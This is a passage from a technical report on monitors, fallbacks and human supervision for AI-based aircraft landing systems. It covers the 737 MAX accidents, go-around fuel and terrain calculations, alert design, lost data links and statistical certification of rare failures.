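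For an override, designers can use a *latch*, which keeps the fallback in control until a separate release condition is met. The release can be automatic, as in Auto GCAS, or require a reset under human supervision.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show how much harm a mistaken override can do. The system responsible, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), was software with no learned component. It could automatically push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. In both accidents, a false reading from one angle-of-attack sensor made it do this repeatedly.

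Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Ejere on 10 March 2019, killing 157 (NTSB, *Investigation of Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302*).

The Lion Air aircraft had shown the same fault the day before. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's official investigator, a stall warning began just after take-off and continued for about 96 minutes, until landing. The captain compared the instruments and worked out that those on the left were wrong. A few seconds after the first officer stopped correcting the trim, the system pushed the nose down again. After three of these movements, the first officer said the control column was too heavy to hold back. The captain switched off the electric trim. When he switched it back on, the movements resumed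 almost immediately, so he turned it off for the rest of the flight.

The Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors. According to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), one was that MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor. Ethiopian investigators said the left sensor failed immediately after take-off, according to Africanews' *Ethiopia state investigators releases final report on deadly 2019 Boeing 737* (2022). The NTSB concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had broken off the sensor's vane, and objected that its evidence was left out of the final report. On either account, one faulty sensor was enough to trigger MCAS.

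The designers had also underestimated *H*. They classified a wrongful activation as "major", two steps below catastrophic, because they expected pilots to correct it quickly. Boeing followed FAA guidance that pilots would respond within three seconds (AirlineRatings, *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*), but the two Lion Air crews took about eight (South China Morning Post, *Indonesia’s Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX*). In a later simulator test, the control column became too heavy to move after two uncorrected activations.

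The NTSB recommended that when manufacturers assume pilots will respond immediately and appropriately, they consider every alert the pilots might be receiving at the time. The same applies to a remote supervisor. If a false reading triggers both an override and a dozen alerts, the supervisor may need much longer than usual to recognise that the monitor is wrong.

Auto GCAS does not start a recovery if it detects a failure in a subsystem it depends on, because a faulty navigation unit could otherwise cause it to roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground.

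Designers can also require agreement between independent sensors before a risky override. Suppose each sensor detects 99% of dangerous situations and gives a false warning in 1% of safe ones. Requiring two sensors to agree reduces false overrides to 0.01%, but raises missed detections to about 2%, because a miss by either sensor prevents the intervention. With three sensors and a majority vote, both figures are about 0.03%. These gains disappear if a common cause makes two of the sensors wrong at once.

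For the cargo aircraft at 97 m, evidence from one sensor may be enough for a go-around, since a mistake would only mean flying another approach. An override that pushes the nose down, or that can repeat indefinitely, needs stronger evidence and a limit on how far it can move the controls.

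## What happens after an intervention, and who takes over?

A simple automatic manoeuvre should take over first, because it can start within a second. Once a person has had time to understand the situation, they can decide what the aircraft does next. On the cargo aircraft's approach, the go-around takes over from the camera network, and a supervisor on the ground then chooses where to land. Whatever or whoever takes over must be able to work in the conditions in which the AI failed.

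### The possible successors

| Successor | What it needs | When it is unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler controller that continues the task | Guidance that does not come from the failed component | At airports without such guidance, or when the aircraft is already outside the controller's limits |
| Go-around | Engine power, fuel and a clear climb path | In the last metres before touchdown, or without enough power to climb |
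| Hold (circling at a safe height) | Fuel, free airspace and a known position | Close to the ground, or late in a flight with little fuel left |
| Diversion | Fuel, and an open airport with suitable weather | Far from any airport, or once fuel falls below the amount needed |
| Emergency landing | Clear ground within reach | Over cities and open water |
| Remote pilot | A data link, time and free attention | In the last seconds of an approach, or in gaps in radio coverage |
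| Pilot on board | An alert, practised pilot and working controls | On every uncrewed flight, or if the pilot is incapacitated |

Switching to a simpler controller disrupts the flight least, because the aircraft still lands where planned. At a large airport, the controller could follow the radio beams of an instrument landing system down to the runway. But operators would want a camera network mainly for airports that lack this equipment, where the simpler controller would have no beams to follow.

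The last few metres of a landing require a separate fallback because it is too late for a go-around. The best remaining option may be a controller that keeps the wings level and completes the landing using the last trusted satellite and inertial position. That works if the aircraft is over the runway, but if it is over a taxiway, no replacement controller can prevent it from landing there, so the monitor must detect the error earlier.

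Diverting an aircraft requires the authority to change its route as well as enough fuel. In the World Economic Forum article, Eding Yi asks how an air taxi that can calculate routes would get the authority to choose a new one in flight. The operator could approve a list of alternate airports before departure and let the aircraft choose only from that list.

### Would the fallback work in the same fog?

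Fog that hides the runway from the camera does not affect satellite or inertial navigation, so the go-around passes the first test. It also needs fuel. Suppose that climbing away uses 3 minutes of fuel, another circuit and approach uses 10, and the flight to the alternate airport uses 25. The aircraft must also land with 30 minutes in reserve. When the monitor orders the go-around, the aircraft needs:

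- 3 + 25 + 30 = 58 minutes of fuel to go around and divert;
- 3 + 10 + 3 + 25 + 30 = 71 minutes to go around, try again, go around a second time and then divert.

The aircraft has 68 minutes of fuel, which is not enough for a second attempt. It can climb and hold for 10 minutes, in case the supervisor wants to consider the options, and then it has to leave.

The climb path also has to be clear. Suppose a ridge rises 200 m above the runway, 5 km ahead of where the monitor detects the fog, and the aircraft climbs 5 m for every 100 m it flies forward. If it starts the go-around at 97 m, it crosses the ridge at about 340 m. If it starts at 6 m, it reaches the ridge at only about 160 m, because it begins the climb lower and much closer to the ridge. It would need to start at 26 m just to clear it. At this airport, the ridge sets the latest safe moment to intervene, unless the fallback can turn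 away from it.

The go-around starts from wherever the aircraft is when the monitor overrides the network. A standard climb path begins over the runway centreline, but the aircraft in our example has drifted left towards the taxiway. Engineers have to check that the climb path clears hangars, masts and the control tower from every position where the monitor might trigger an override.

A go-around only postpones the landing. If the aircraft diverts to an airport in the same fog and uses the same network there, it will have the same problem with less fuel. The alternate airport needs either clear weather or guidance that does not depend on the camera. An emergency landing has a similar weakness if the aircraft relies on the camera to check that the site is empty.

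A fallback can also fail before it is needed, for example if somebody jams the satellite signal while the network is still steering correctly. So the monitor should check the fallback throughout the approach and end the approach early if the fallback is about to become unavailable. If it waited until the network failed too, the aircraft would have neither the network nor the fallback to guide it.

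### Garmin Autoland

Automation already takes over from human pilots in an emergency. Garmin Autoland, a conventional system for small aircraft, received its first certification in May 2020. By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft had it, according to Garmin (2026). US and European authorities have also approved emergency autoland on a new turboprop, the PC-12 PRO (Ryan, 2026, *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval*).

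A pilot or passenger can start Autoland by pressing a button. It also starts automatically if the pilot does not touch the controls for a certain time, or if the cabin loses pressure. It then chooses an airport, flies there and broadcasts its intentions by radio. Near the airport it lowers the flaps and landing gear, and after touchdown it brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines.

Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, counts only one recorded use of Autoland in a real emergency. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) describes the flight, on 20 December 2025. A twin-engine King Air with two pilots and no passengers suddenly lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet over Colorado. Both pilots put on oxygen masks. Autoland engaged because cabin pressure had fallen too low, selected Rocky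 Mountain Metropolitan Airport and landed the aircraft there safely.

The pilots were conscious throughout. Their company said they left the system engaged because they were in cloud, over mountains and in icing conditions, and did not know why the pressure had failed. Another reason was that the system was "all-or-nothing", so they could not leave some tasks to it and do the rest themselves. They watched its performance and were ready to take over.

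Autoland meets the main requirement for a fallback, because thin air can disable a pilot but does not stop a computer from flying. However, one successful landing, in the King Air, is weak evidence of reliability, because a system that failed 19 times out of 20 would still have a 5% chance of succeeding on its first real use. The main reason to trust Autoland is its certification evidence.

### Bainbridge's argument

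At Level 3A, the automatic fallback is followed by a person who steps in only when alerted and may not have been watching. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this is a difficult role in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate, so people are left with the ones that were too hard.
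2. People are also expected to monitor the automation, but they are poor at watching for rare events.
3. Skills fade without practice, and someone who has not been controlling a process has no detailed picture of its current state.
4. A takeover usually happens because something is wrong. The operator therefore needs more skill than usual, at the moment when they have had the least recent practice.

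Bainbridge added that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it. If ice builds up on one wing, an autopilot might compensate with more and more aileron, and the operator might notice nothing until it can't move the ailerons any further. She concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs help, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026), a paper on AI in critical infrastructure, concludes that neither AI nor human judgement is sufficient by itself in a crisis. AI may fail when events go beyond what its designers modelled, while stress and too much information impair human judgement.

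An automatic go-around weakens Bainbridge's objection, because the supervisor does not have to fly the aircraft out of danger. The supervisor must still make the decisions that nobody could automate. For example, if fog has closed the alternate airport too and there are 55 minutes of fuel left, a supervisor who has had an uneventful shift must quickly choose between several bad options.

### What EASA's reduced-crew study found

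The best recent European evidence on handing control to an unprepared pilot comes from airliners. Manufacturers want to let one pilot fly alone during cruise while the other sleeps, which is called extended minimum-crew operations (eMCOs). EASA commissioned the Dutch and German aerospace centres to find out whether this could be as safe as having two pilots in the cockpit. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) draws on interviews, a survey, published research and two sets of simulator experiments, one studying sleepiness, fatigue and boredom in an Airbus A320 simulator and the other studying failures in an A350 simulator.

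| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| How long does grogginess last after waking? | Up to 35 minutes in earlier research, although the A320 experiment found no effect on crew performance |
| How quickly does a pilot notice that a colleague is incapacitated? | After 90 seconds on average in a simulation, and available sensors were less reliable than a colleague |
| Did crews handle an engine fire worse after an interrupted rest? | No measurable difference, but crews found it hard to work as a team again |
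| Does it help to call the second pilot early? | Pilots who did so as a medical emergency developed had a lower workload than those who waited |
| What happens without a second person to check decisions? | One pilot initially made a mistake in choosing a diversion airport, and the crew corrected it only after the other pilot returned |

Rutten and colleagues concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated". Their main concerns were incapacitation, sleepiness after waking and the loss of cross-checking. EASA reached the same conclusion about current cockpits, and AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025) reports that EASA wants more research and new technology before going further. IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, argues that automation cannot make up for the missing pilot without compromising safety. That claim goes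 beyond the study, which found only that nobody had yet shown a solution. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of some systems they planned to use.

These results may not fully apply to a supervisor on the ground. The 35 minutes matter only if the operator lets supervisors sleep on duty. The A320 experiment also had few participants, so it could have missed a real difference in performance. Boredom and missing cross-checks are more directly relevant. Pilots flying alone reported being bored throughout, and a remote supervisor with nothing to do until an alert arrives probably would be too.

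A supervisor can also faint or leave the desk. Given the 90-second figure, an aircraft one nautical mile from the runway would land 44 seconds before a colleague noticed. Even the two Lion Air crews, already at the controls, took about eight seconds to respond, so a remote supervisor cannot be the first to take over on this approach.

### One supervisor, several aircraft

Supervising a fleet adds a delay on top of the supervisor's own thinking time, because an alert can arrive while they are still handling another. If one supervisor looks after 10 aircraft, each aircraft raises an alert once every 10 hours on average, and each alert takes 5 minutes to handle, the supervisor is busy for 5 minutes in every hour. About 1 alert in 12 therefore has to wait. With 30 aircraft, the share rises to 1 in 4.

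These averages assume that alerts arrive at random, but fog makes them arrive together. If five aircraft are approaching the same airport when fog forms, the fifth alert waits 20 minutes, twice as long as our aircraft can hold with its remaining fuel. An operator should therefore size the fleet for the worst plausible cluster of alerts and have other staff who can take over some of the aircraft.

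In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. They argue that an overseer needs to understand that action is necessary and have enough control to take it. The supervisor in this example has neither the understanding nor the control to act on the fifth aircraft until they have dealt with the first four.

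### What the alert must contain

A useful alert explains what failed, how much time remains and what the aircraft will do if nobody answers. For the cargo aircraft, the alert after the go-around might contain this information:

- **Failure:** the monitor has disconnected the camera network. Image contrast is below its limit, and the camera and satellite positions disagree by 25 m.
- **Current state:** the aircraft is climbing straight ahead, with engines, satellite navigation and inertial sensors working normally.
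- **Time:** there are 10 minutes to decide before it must leave for the alternate.
- **Default:** without an answer, it will hold until then and divert.
- **Choices:** the supervisor can order an earlier diversion or choose another approved airport. There is not enough fuel for a second approach.

The most important choice is what the aircraft does by default if the supervisor doesn't respond. The default must be safe, because the supervisor may be busy, confused or absent. It also lets the supervisor accept the aircraft's plan by doing nothing, so they can save their attention for cases where the plan is wrong.

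The alert should report what the sensors measured and present any cause as tentative. In the Colorado emergency, Autoland broadcast "pilot incapacitation", followed by the aircraft's position, the intended runway and a landing time 19 minutes away. The position and plan helped the controllers, who closed the airport to other traffic. But the diagnosis was wrong, because the system had detected low cabin pressure, not an unconscious pilot. A controller or supervisor who believes a wrong diagnosis may stop looking for the real problem.

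In their airliner study, Rutten and colleagues recommend that a pilot returning after the first alert review a summary of how the aircraft's condition has developed, and then receive a briefing from the pilot who has been flying. A remote supervisor has no colleague in the cockpit, so the display has to provide both the summary and the briefing. For example, it could replay the last 30 seconds of camera images beside the satellite track, so that the supervisor can see the network's answer move from the runway to the taxiway. The researchers also recommend preparing diversion plans before the flight, which leaves less to do when the alert comes.

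EASA's description of a workable human role includes training, responsibility and recovery, as well as alerting and override. A good display will not help much if the supervisor last practised a diversion two years ago. Regular simulator practice in handling rare failures is the obvious remedy for the fading skills that Bainbridge described.

### When the data link is lost

Sharma and Pursiainen infer from recent international standards that high autonomy is acceptable in critical infrastructure only if people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take control in time. People can do none of these things once an aircraft loses its data link. A Level 3A aircraft then has to fly without human oversight, as a Level 3B aircraft does, whether or not anyone approved it for that.

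What it should do depends on the phase of flight:

- In cruise, it can continue on its planned route for a limited time while it tries to reconnect.
- Before the approach, it should not start a camera landing that nobody can supervise. It can hold, and then divert to an airport where it can land by conventional means.
- On final approach, a break of a few seconds is a poor reason to go around if every other check is passing, because the supervisor could hardly have helped in that time anyway.
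- During a go-around, it should complete the climb and follow the default in the last alert.

The supervisor and air traffic controllers need to know these rules in advance so that they can predict where a silent aircraft will go. Automatic radio broadcasts also help. During most of the King Air's emergency, the controllers could not talk to the pilots and treated the aircraft as having no radio, but they learned from its broadcasts which runway to clear.

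The aircraft also needs a way to confirm that its alerts are arriving. An automatic receipt from the ground station shows that the link works, and a button press from the supervisor shows that a person has seen the alert. If only the receipt comes back, the operator can send the alert to another supervisor. If neither comes back, the aircraft should operate as if no supervisor is available.

When a lost link is restored, the aircraft may receive commands that are no longer safe to follow. Suppose the supervisor orders the aircraft to continue its approach, but the link drops and the command arrives 40 seconds later, after the monitor has ordered a go-around. Obeying it could send the aircraft back towards the ground. Each command therefore needs a time limit and a condition, such as "only while still on approach", and the aircraft should reject the command if the time limit has passed or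 the condition is no longer met.

### Giving control back to the AI

The component's own confidence is poor evidence that it has recovered. Rutten and colleagues found the same problem in people, since pilots who have just woken up tend to overestimate how well they can perform. Someone or something independent has to decide, and the appropriate person depends on when control would return:

| When control would return | Who should authorise it | What they would need to see |
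|---|---|---|
| On the same approach | Nobody | The aircraft completes its go-around |
| Later in the same flight | The supervisor | A known cause that has gone, and passing checks from the monitor |
| On the next flight | The operator's safety staff | The flight log, and an inspection of the camera and computer |
| After repeated overrides across a fleet | The manufacturer, with the authority's agreement | A corrected network or narrower operating limits, and new test results |

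This division resembles the layers that Gaube and colleagues describe, in which some overseers intervene in real time while others study many cases and redesign the system or enforce the rules. A supervisor has too little information to judge whether fog has exposed a general weakness in the network, while an engineer studying 200 overrides cannot help with a landing in progress.

If the aircraft has diverted to an airport in clear weather and the supervisor wants to use the camera network again, a cautious method is to let the network run without controlling the aircraft while conventional navigation flies the first part of the approach. mefby reports that EASA's draft allows such "shadow operations" to gather in-service experience. Between 3 and 1.5 nautical miles from the runway, the monitor could compare about 2,000 images with the satellite position in 69 seconds.

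Agreement on those images would mean the network probably had not chosen another taxiway, although an error of a few metres could still go unnoticed. A good result in clear weather does not show that the network works in fog, so the supervisor should restore control for this approach only. If nobody knows why the network failed, the override should stay in place until an engineer has investigated.

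The supervisor may need an exception when every alternative is worse. If the aircraft is almost out of fuel and the only other option is landing in a field near houses, using a suspect network to land on a clear runway could be safer. The system should allow this through a deliberate action that it records, and the monitor should keep checking the flight path.

Level 3B has no supervisor to make that judgement. The simplest safe rule is to leave the network disconnected until after landing. Every flight then has to carry enough fuel to reach an airport where the aircraft can land without the camera.

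## How can a regulator be shown that the monitor is good enough?

An applicant has to support four claims: the monitor detects what it should, acts in time, seldom acts wrongly, and does not fail together with the learned component. Tests can show that a monitor misses fewer than about 1 in 1,000 dangerous errors, but they cannot show directly that a landing system fails less than once in a billion hours. The remaining evidence has to come from a simple design, mathematical proof, and an analysis of what the monitor and the learned component share.

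### Evidence for the four claims

| Claim | Strongest evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| It detects what it should | Proof that the software applies its rules correctly, and thousands of injected faults | Dangers for which nobody wrote a rule or a fault |
| It acts in time | A worst-case calculation of every delay, checked in flight | Conditions outside the calculation, such as a stronger downdraught |
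| It seldom acts wrongly | Months of background operation on real approaches | Rare weather and new airports |
| It fails independently | A list of everything the two share, and tests that disable each shared item | Shared causes missing from the list |

A proof covers every possible input, which no test programme can do. Engineers could prove, for example, that the monitor always orders a go-around when the aircraft has been outside its corridor for 15 consecutive images. Johnson and Butler warn in *Design for Validation* that such proofs are practical only if designers build the system to suit them, which is another reason to keep the monitor simple. The proof assumes that the position measurements and the choice of corridor are correct.

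A simulator can produce large numbers of dangerous test cases, such as 3,000 flights into fog overnight. But if it draws fog as an even grey haze and real fog is patchy, the test will be easier than real flight. The applicant should therefore recreate recorded flights in the simulator and check that the monitor reacts as it did in the air.

Flight tests are slow and expensive, but they include the real sensors and engine. Testers can safely test a go-around from 6 m by storing a runway height that is 500 m too high, so that the go-around begins 506 m above the ground. This checks the delays and the climb but not the camera, because there is no runway at that height for it to detect.

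In background operation, the monitor runs on ordinary flights without any authority and records what it would have done. This measures false alarms quickly, since ten aircraft that each make four approaches a day complete 3,000 approaches in 75 days. Missed detections take far longer to measure. If 10 in 100,000 approaches involve a dangerous failure, as in the earlier example, the same ten aircraft would need about 2,000 years to encounter 3,000 such approaches. The network is also not steering, so its errors never push the aircraft off course, and the monitor is never tested on the positions that would result.

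### How many tests are enough?

If the monitor misses each dangerous error with probability *p*, the chance that it catches all of *n* independent errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually ask for 95% confidence, so they rule out any *p* that would produce such a clean result less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ to 0.05 gives:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

A claim of 1 miss in 1,000 therefore needs about 3,000 tests without a miss. If there is one miss, the applicant needs about 4,700 tests in total, and if there are two, about 6,300. If the developer repairs the monitor after a miss, the count starts again, because the earlier tests were of a different monitor.

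Three thousand images from one foggy approach are closer to one test than to 3,000. The mix of cases matters too. Suppose half of the network's real errors occur in low sun, but only 30 of the 3,000 tests do. If the monitor catches all 30, that shows only that it misses fewer than 1 in 10 low-sun errors, so it could still be missing nearly 1 in 20 of all errors. The tests have to be real domain exits and network errors, or faithful reproductions of them, in realistic proportions.

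Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that measuring reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though it will not be practical for all software. He warns that where measurement is possible, a developer who merely follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. A monitor is a good candidate for measurement because 1 miss in 1,000 errors is a far easier target than 1 failure in a billion hours.

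### Why testing cannot reach one failure in a billion hours

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long a test would have to run to observe one failure of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. Such a system fails about once per 10 billion hours, so the test would take over a million years with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running day and night.

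The usual target for catastrophic failures, one per billion flight hours, is ten times less demanding. By the rule above, showing that a system meets it still requires 3 billion flight hours without a failure. Littlewood and Rushby's example fleet of 100 aircraft would take 10,000 years to fly that many hours.

Butler and Finelli also examined three possible shortcuts:

- **Extrapolating from repairs.** Software usually improves as developers remove bugs, so a model might predict when it will be good enough. Using data from six programs, they found that even if the trend continued perfectly, just finding the last necessary bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.
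- **Testing faster than real time.** This can work for slow systems. One that receives a single input a day, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, would need about 1.3 years. A flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second.
- **Combining versions that fail independently.** Multiplying two moderate failure rates gives a tiny one, but nobody can confirm the independence by experiment, because joint failures are too rare to observe.

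A monitor relies on the third shortcut. Suppose the network makes a dangerous error on 1 in 10,000 approaches and the monitor misses 1 in 1,000 of those errors. Testing them separately takes about 30,000 approaches for the network and 3,000 errors for the monitor, whereas testing them together takes 30 million approaches. Separate testing is justified only if the 3,000 errors resemble those the network will make in service, including errors in conditions that also make the monitor less reliable. Even a small share of such errors matters, as the earlier fog calculation showed.

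### Certifying rare failures with Hoeffding's inequality

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes certifying AI statistically, on the model of aviation. An authority first sets an acceptable failure rate and a range of disturbances, such as glare or a scratched lens. Sampling then produces an upper bound on the network's true failure rate. Levy and Perl give the example of a rate of one in a billion with 99% confidence, and note that Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer calculate the sample size in advance.

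The inequality limits how far an observed average is likely to be from the true one. For *n* independent samples, the chance that the true failure rate exceeds the observed rate by *t* or more is at most e^(−2*nt*²). In the best case the developer observes no failures, so *t* is one in a billion. Setting the chance to 1% gives:

*n* = ln(100) / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸

A zero-failure test, which uses the same reasoning as the 3/*n* rule, needs far fewer:

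*n* = ln(100) / 10⁻⁹ ≈ 4.6 × 10⁹

| Method | Samples needed | Time at a million images a second |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding's inequality | 2.3 billion billion | 73,000 years |
| Zero-failure test | 4.6 billion | 77 minutes |

Hoeffding's inequality needs 500 million times as many samples because it has to hold for every failure rate, including 50%, where results vary most from sample to sample. Its bound doesn't get tighter when failures are very rare, even though the results then hardly vary.

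The 77 minutes are misleading, however, because they apply to a failure rate per image, while aviation's target is per hour. At 30 images a second, an hour contains 108,000 images. If a single wrong image counted as a failure, the zero-failure test would take about 16 years at the same speed, and all the images would have to be independent and realistic.

The sampling method starts from images that the network classifies correctly and then disturbs them, so it leaves out errors on undisturbed images, which were common in Dario and colleagues' runway experiment. It also estimates failure rates by fitting a bell curve to the network's scores. In a comparison on text with simulated typing errors, its estimates of about 94% were within 0.17 percentage points of the exact values. That is accurate enough for most purposes, but an error of that size is 1.7 million times the failure rate in the proposal.

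Levy and Perl acknowledge that the formal guarantee does not hold if the scores do not follow a bell curve. They also limit the certificate to the tested range of disturbances and want a runtime monitor to trigger a fallback outside it. The certificate would therefore depend on a working monitor and could not replace one.

### EASA's research on flight-control monitors

EASA has already funded research on how to test a monitor of this kind, although for conventional software. The research covered *flight control laws*, the formulas that turn a pilot's commands into movements of the control surfaces. Developers rely mainly on a disciplined process to keep errors out of these formulas, but an error can stay hidden until an unusual situation exposes it. *Flight control laws and air data monitors* (Ziehm, 2024) reports on a two-year project by Liebherr-Aerospace and the Technical University of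 Berlin to find independent monitors that would catch such errors.

The monitor had to be much simpler than the control laws and independent of them. It also had to respond only to catastrophic failures and cause no false alarms in any foreseeable conditions. The team proposed 24 monitoring functions:

- 5 check limits, such as bank angle and airspeed.
- 10 check the aircraft's behaviour, such as whether it rolls when the pilot's hands are off the controls.
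- 6 check the commands that the control laws send.
- 3 compare those commands with the output of a second set of control laws.

The team had few accidents from which to draw realistic errors, so it classified failures by their effect. Some errors change the output whatever the input is, and testers can imitate these by overwriting the output. Others appear only with certain inputs, and imitating those required changing the source code.

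*Test Conditions for Evaluation of FCL-Monitor Effectiveness* (Chernetsov, 2023) reports separate tests for detection and false alarms. The detection tests combined a starting flight condition, an injected failure and a manoeuvre. The false-alarm tests called for abrupt manoeuvres, wind, turbulence and icing, because a gust can look much like a control error. Ziehm lists this ambiguity among the main difficulties, along with choosing thresholds and confirmation times.

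The same approach would suit the cargo aircraft. In the easy test, engineers overwrite the network's output with a runway position 20 m to the left. In a harder test, they deliberately train the network to fail only when its input shows a wet taxiway in fog. The harder test is worth the extra effort because the error then occurs in conditions that might also mislead the monitor.

### The Boeing and EASA taxiing project

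Boeing and EASA are assessing an automated-taxi system together, partly to improve EASA's guidance by applying it to a real design. In this system, a learned component recognises objects and markings, and a separate control system operates the steering, brakes and engine under a pilot's supervision.

Boeing (2025) describes Cessna Caravan demonstrations at NASA's site in which engineers in a trailer transcribed air traffic control instructions and sent them to the aircraft. The crew accepted each instruction, then either taxied by hand or switched on the automatic system. The team also recreated normal airport activity digitally because the site was unrealistically quiet. Warwick adds that the demonstrations included a runway safety system based on machine learning.

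In June 2025 Boeing was still analysing the data to see whether everything had worked as designed, and it published no error rates with its account. The pilots were responsible for watching the system, as they would be with an autopilot. The demonstrations are therefore useful evidence about automated taxiing but give no miss rate for an independent monitor.

### How much credit does a monitor earn?

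A good monitor may reduce what a manufacturer has to prove about the network, depending on which document the authority accepts.

ASTM F3269, an industry standard for runtime assurance, is the most favourable because it lets a complex function fall short of the full assurance level if the monitor and backup meet that level. Collins Aerospace followed it in the earlier Boeing taxiing tests. An authority still has to accept the standard for a particular aircraft.

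SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, are writing a joint standard for developing learned components, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) limits the first issue to components that learn from labelled examples before entering service and do not change afterwards. That issue covers only levels C and D, so a developer cannot use it if the safety assessment assigns the component level A or B. A monitor can help only during the safety assessment, where the developer can use it to persuade the authority to accept level C for the network.

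The joint standard is late. The first ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee was then aiming for June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* gave a new target of the third quarter and noted that EASA's first rule proposal on AI refers to the draft. In early December 2026, the responsible working group's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December.

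The US regulator, the FAA, prefers to learn from individual projects. The principles in its AI roadmap include using existing regulation where possible and proceeding in small steps (FAA, 2024). When a design does not fit the existing rules, the FAA and the applicant agree on the necessary evidence in an *issue paper*. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes one for a small Collins Aerospace network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The function was only level D, and the pilot made the decision. The network was not given easier requirements for being just one part of a larger system.

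Bezzecchi and colleagues report the same principle at EASA, where a learned component must meet all the requirements of its assigned level. That principle does not settle whether an independent monitor can lower the level assigned. If the authority accepts the allocation that Fenn and colleagues describe, the monitor can lower it, and the network needs only level C.

| Document | Status in early December 2026 | Credit for a monitor |
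|---|---|---|
| ASTM F3269 | Published in 2017 and revised in 2021 | Explicit, if the authority accepts the standard |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft | Indirect: the network must already be at level C or D |
| FAA roadmap and issue papers | In use, project by project | Negotiated, with no fixed amount |
| EASA's assurance objectives | 2024 guidance complete, 2026 draft not final | Down to level C at most, and monitoring is itself an objective |

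The two authorities also want different evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned about the joint standard's emphasis on the development process, because the agency wants to evaluate the finished component. It expects measurements such as typical error and sensitivity to small changes in the input. EASA asks for both performance figures and detailed records of data and training. A manufacturer that wants to sell in both markets should therefore collect both kinds from the start.

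### What a level A argument might look like

In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, an FAA-sponsored study, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) try to build the argument for the hardest case, a hypothetical level A system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centreline after touchdown. The system has three cameras, each with its own neural network and a filter that rejects abnormal images. The study does not represent FAA policy.

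The argument uses the *Overarching Properties*, a framework that the FAA and NASA are considering for software that existing standards do not suit. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, give the three properties:

- Intent: the specified behaviour is what people actually want.
- Correctness: the product behaves as specified in foreseeable conditions.
- Innocuity: anything in the product beyond the specification does no unacceptable harm.

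The monitor on American Airlines Flight 903, which was correct but failed on intent, shows why the first two need separate evidence.

In Paul and colleagues' hazard analysis, the network produces no output when the filter rejects an unfamiliar image. If this happens on all three channels, the aircraft loses its steering guidance. They classify that loss as catastrophic, the same as wrong guidance. Darkness could plausibly trigger rejections on all three channels, because it affects all three cameras. The network they used also had a mean squared error four to six times as large at night as in daytime. A monitor that can only reject bad inputs therefore adds little to the safety case for this design unless something else can steer the aircraft.

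Luettig and colleagues applied both the Overarching Properties and EASA's guidance to a simpler system, which identifies the lights connected to an aircraft computer. Many of EASA's objectives did not apply because they assume a human user, and neither this system nor a Level 3B system has one. Using the Overarching Properties, the researchers found several weaknesses in the argument for the network.

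Some basic questions remain open. AVSI, an aerospace research cooperative, asked whether Simplex monitors can work for every machine-learning application, and under what conditions they cannot. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), published by the FAA, assessed runtime assurance among other techniques and still recommended new AI-specific standards and more research on real-time monitoring.

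### Surveillance after entry into service

Approval depends on assumptions about how often the network errs and how the monitor responds, and only service experience can confirm those assumptions. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA calls its approach to AI "life-cycle oriented".

Near misses can reveal a problem sooner than the log of overrides. If the sequential test described earlier intervenes at a total of 10, the operator should also look at approaches on which the total reached 8 and fell back. For each go-around, the log should include the aircraft's height above the ground when it stopped descending. If that margin shrinks from 3 m to 2 m over a year, it is a warning even if no aircraft has touched the ground.

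A missed detection leaves no alert in the log, so the operator has to look for misses in flights where the monitor raised none. Computers can do this after landing by reconstructing the aircraft's path more accurately than the receiver could in flight and comparing it with the network's outputs. Any large disagreement that the monitor did not flag is a miss, even if the aircraft landed safely.

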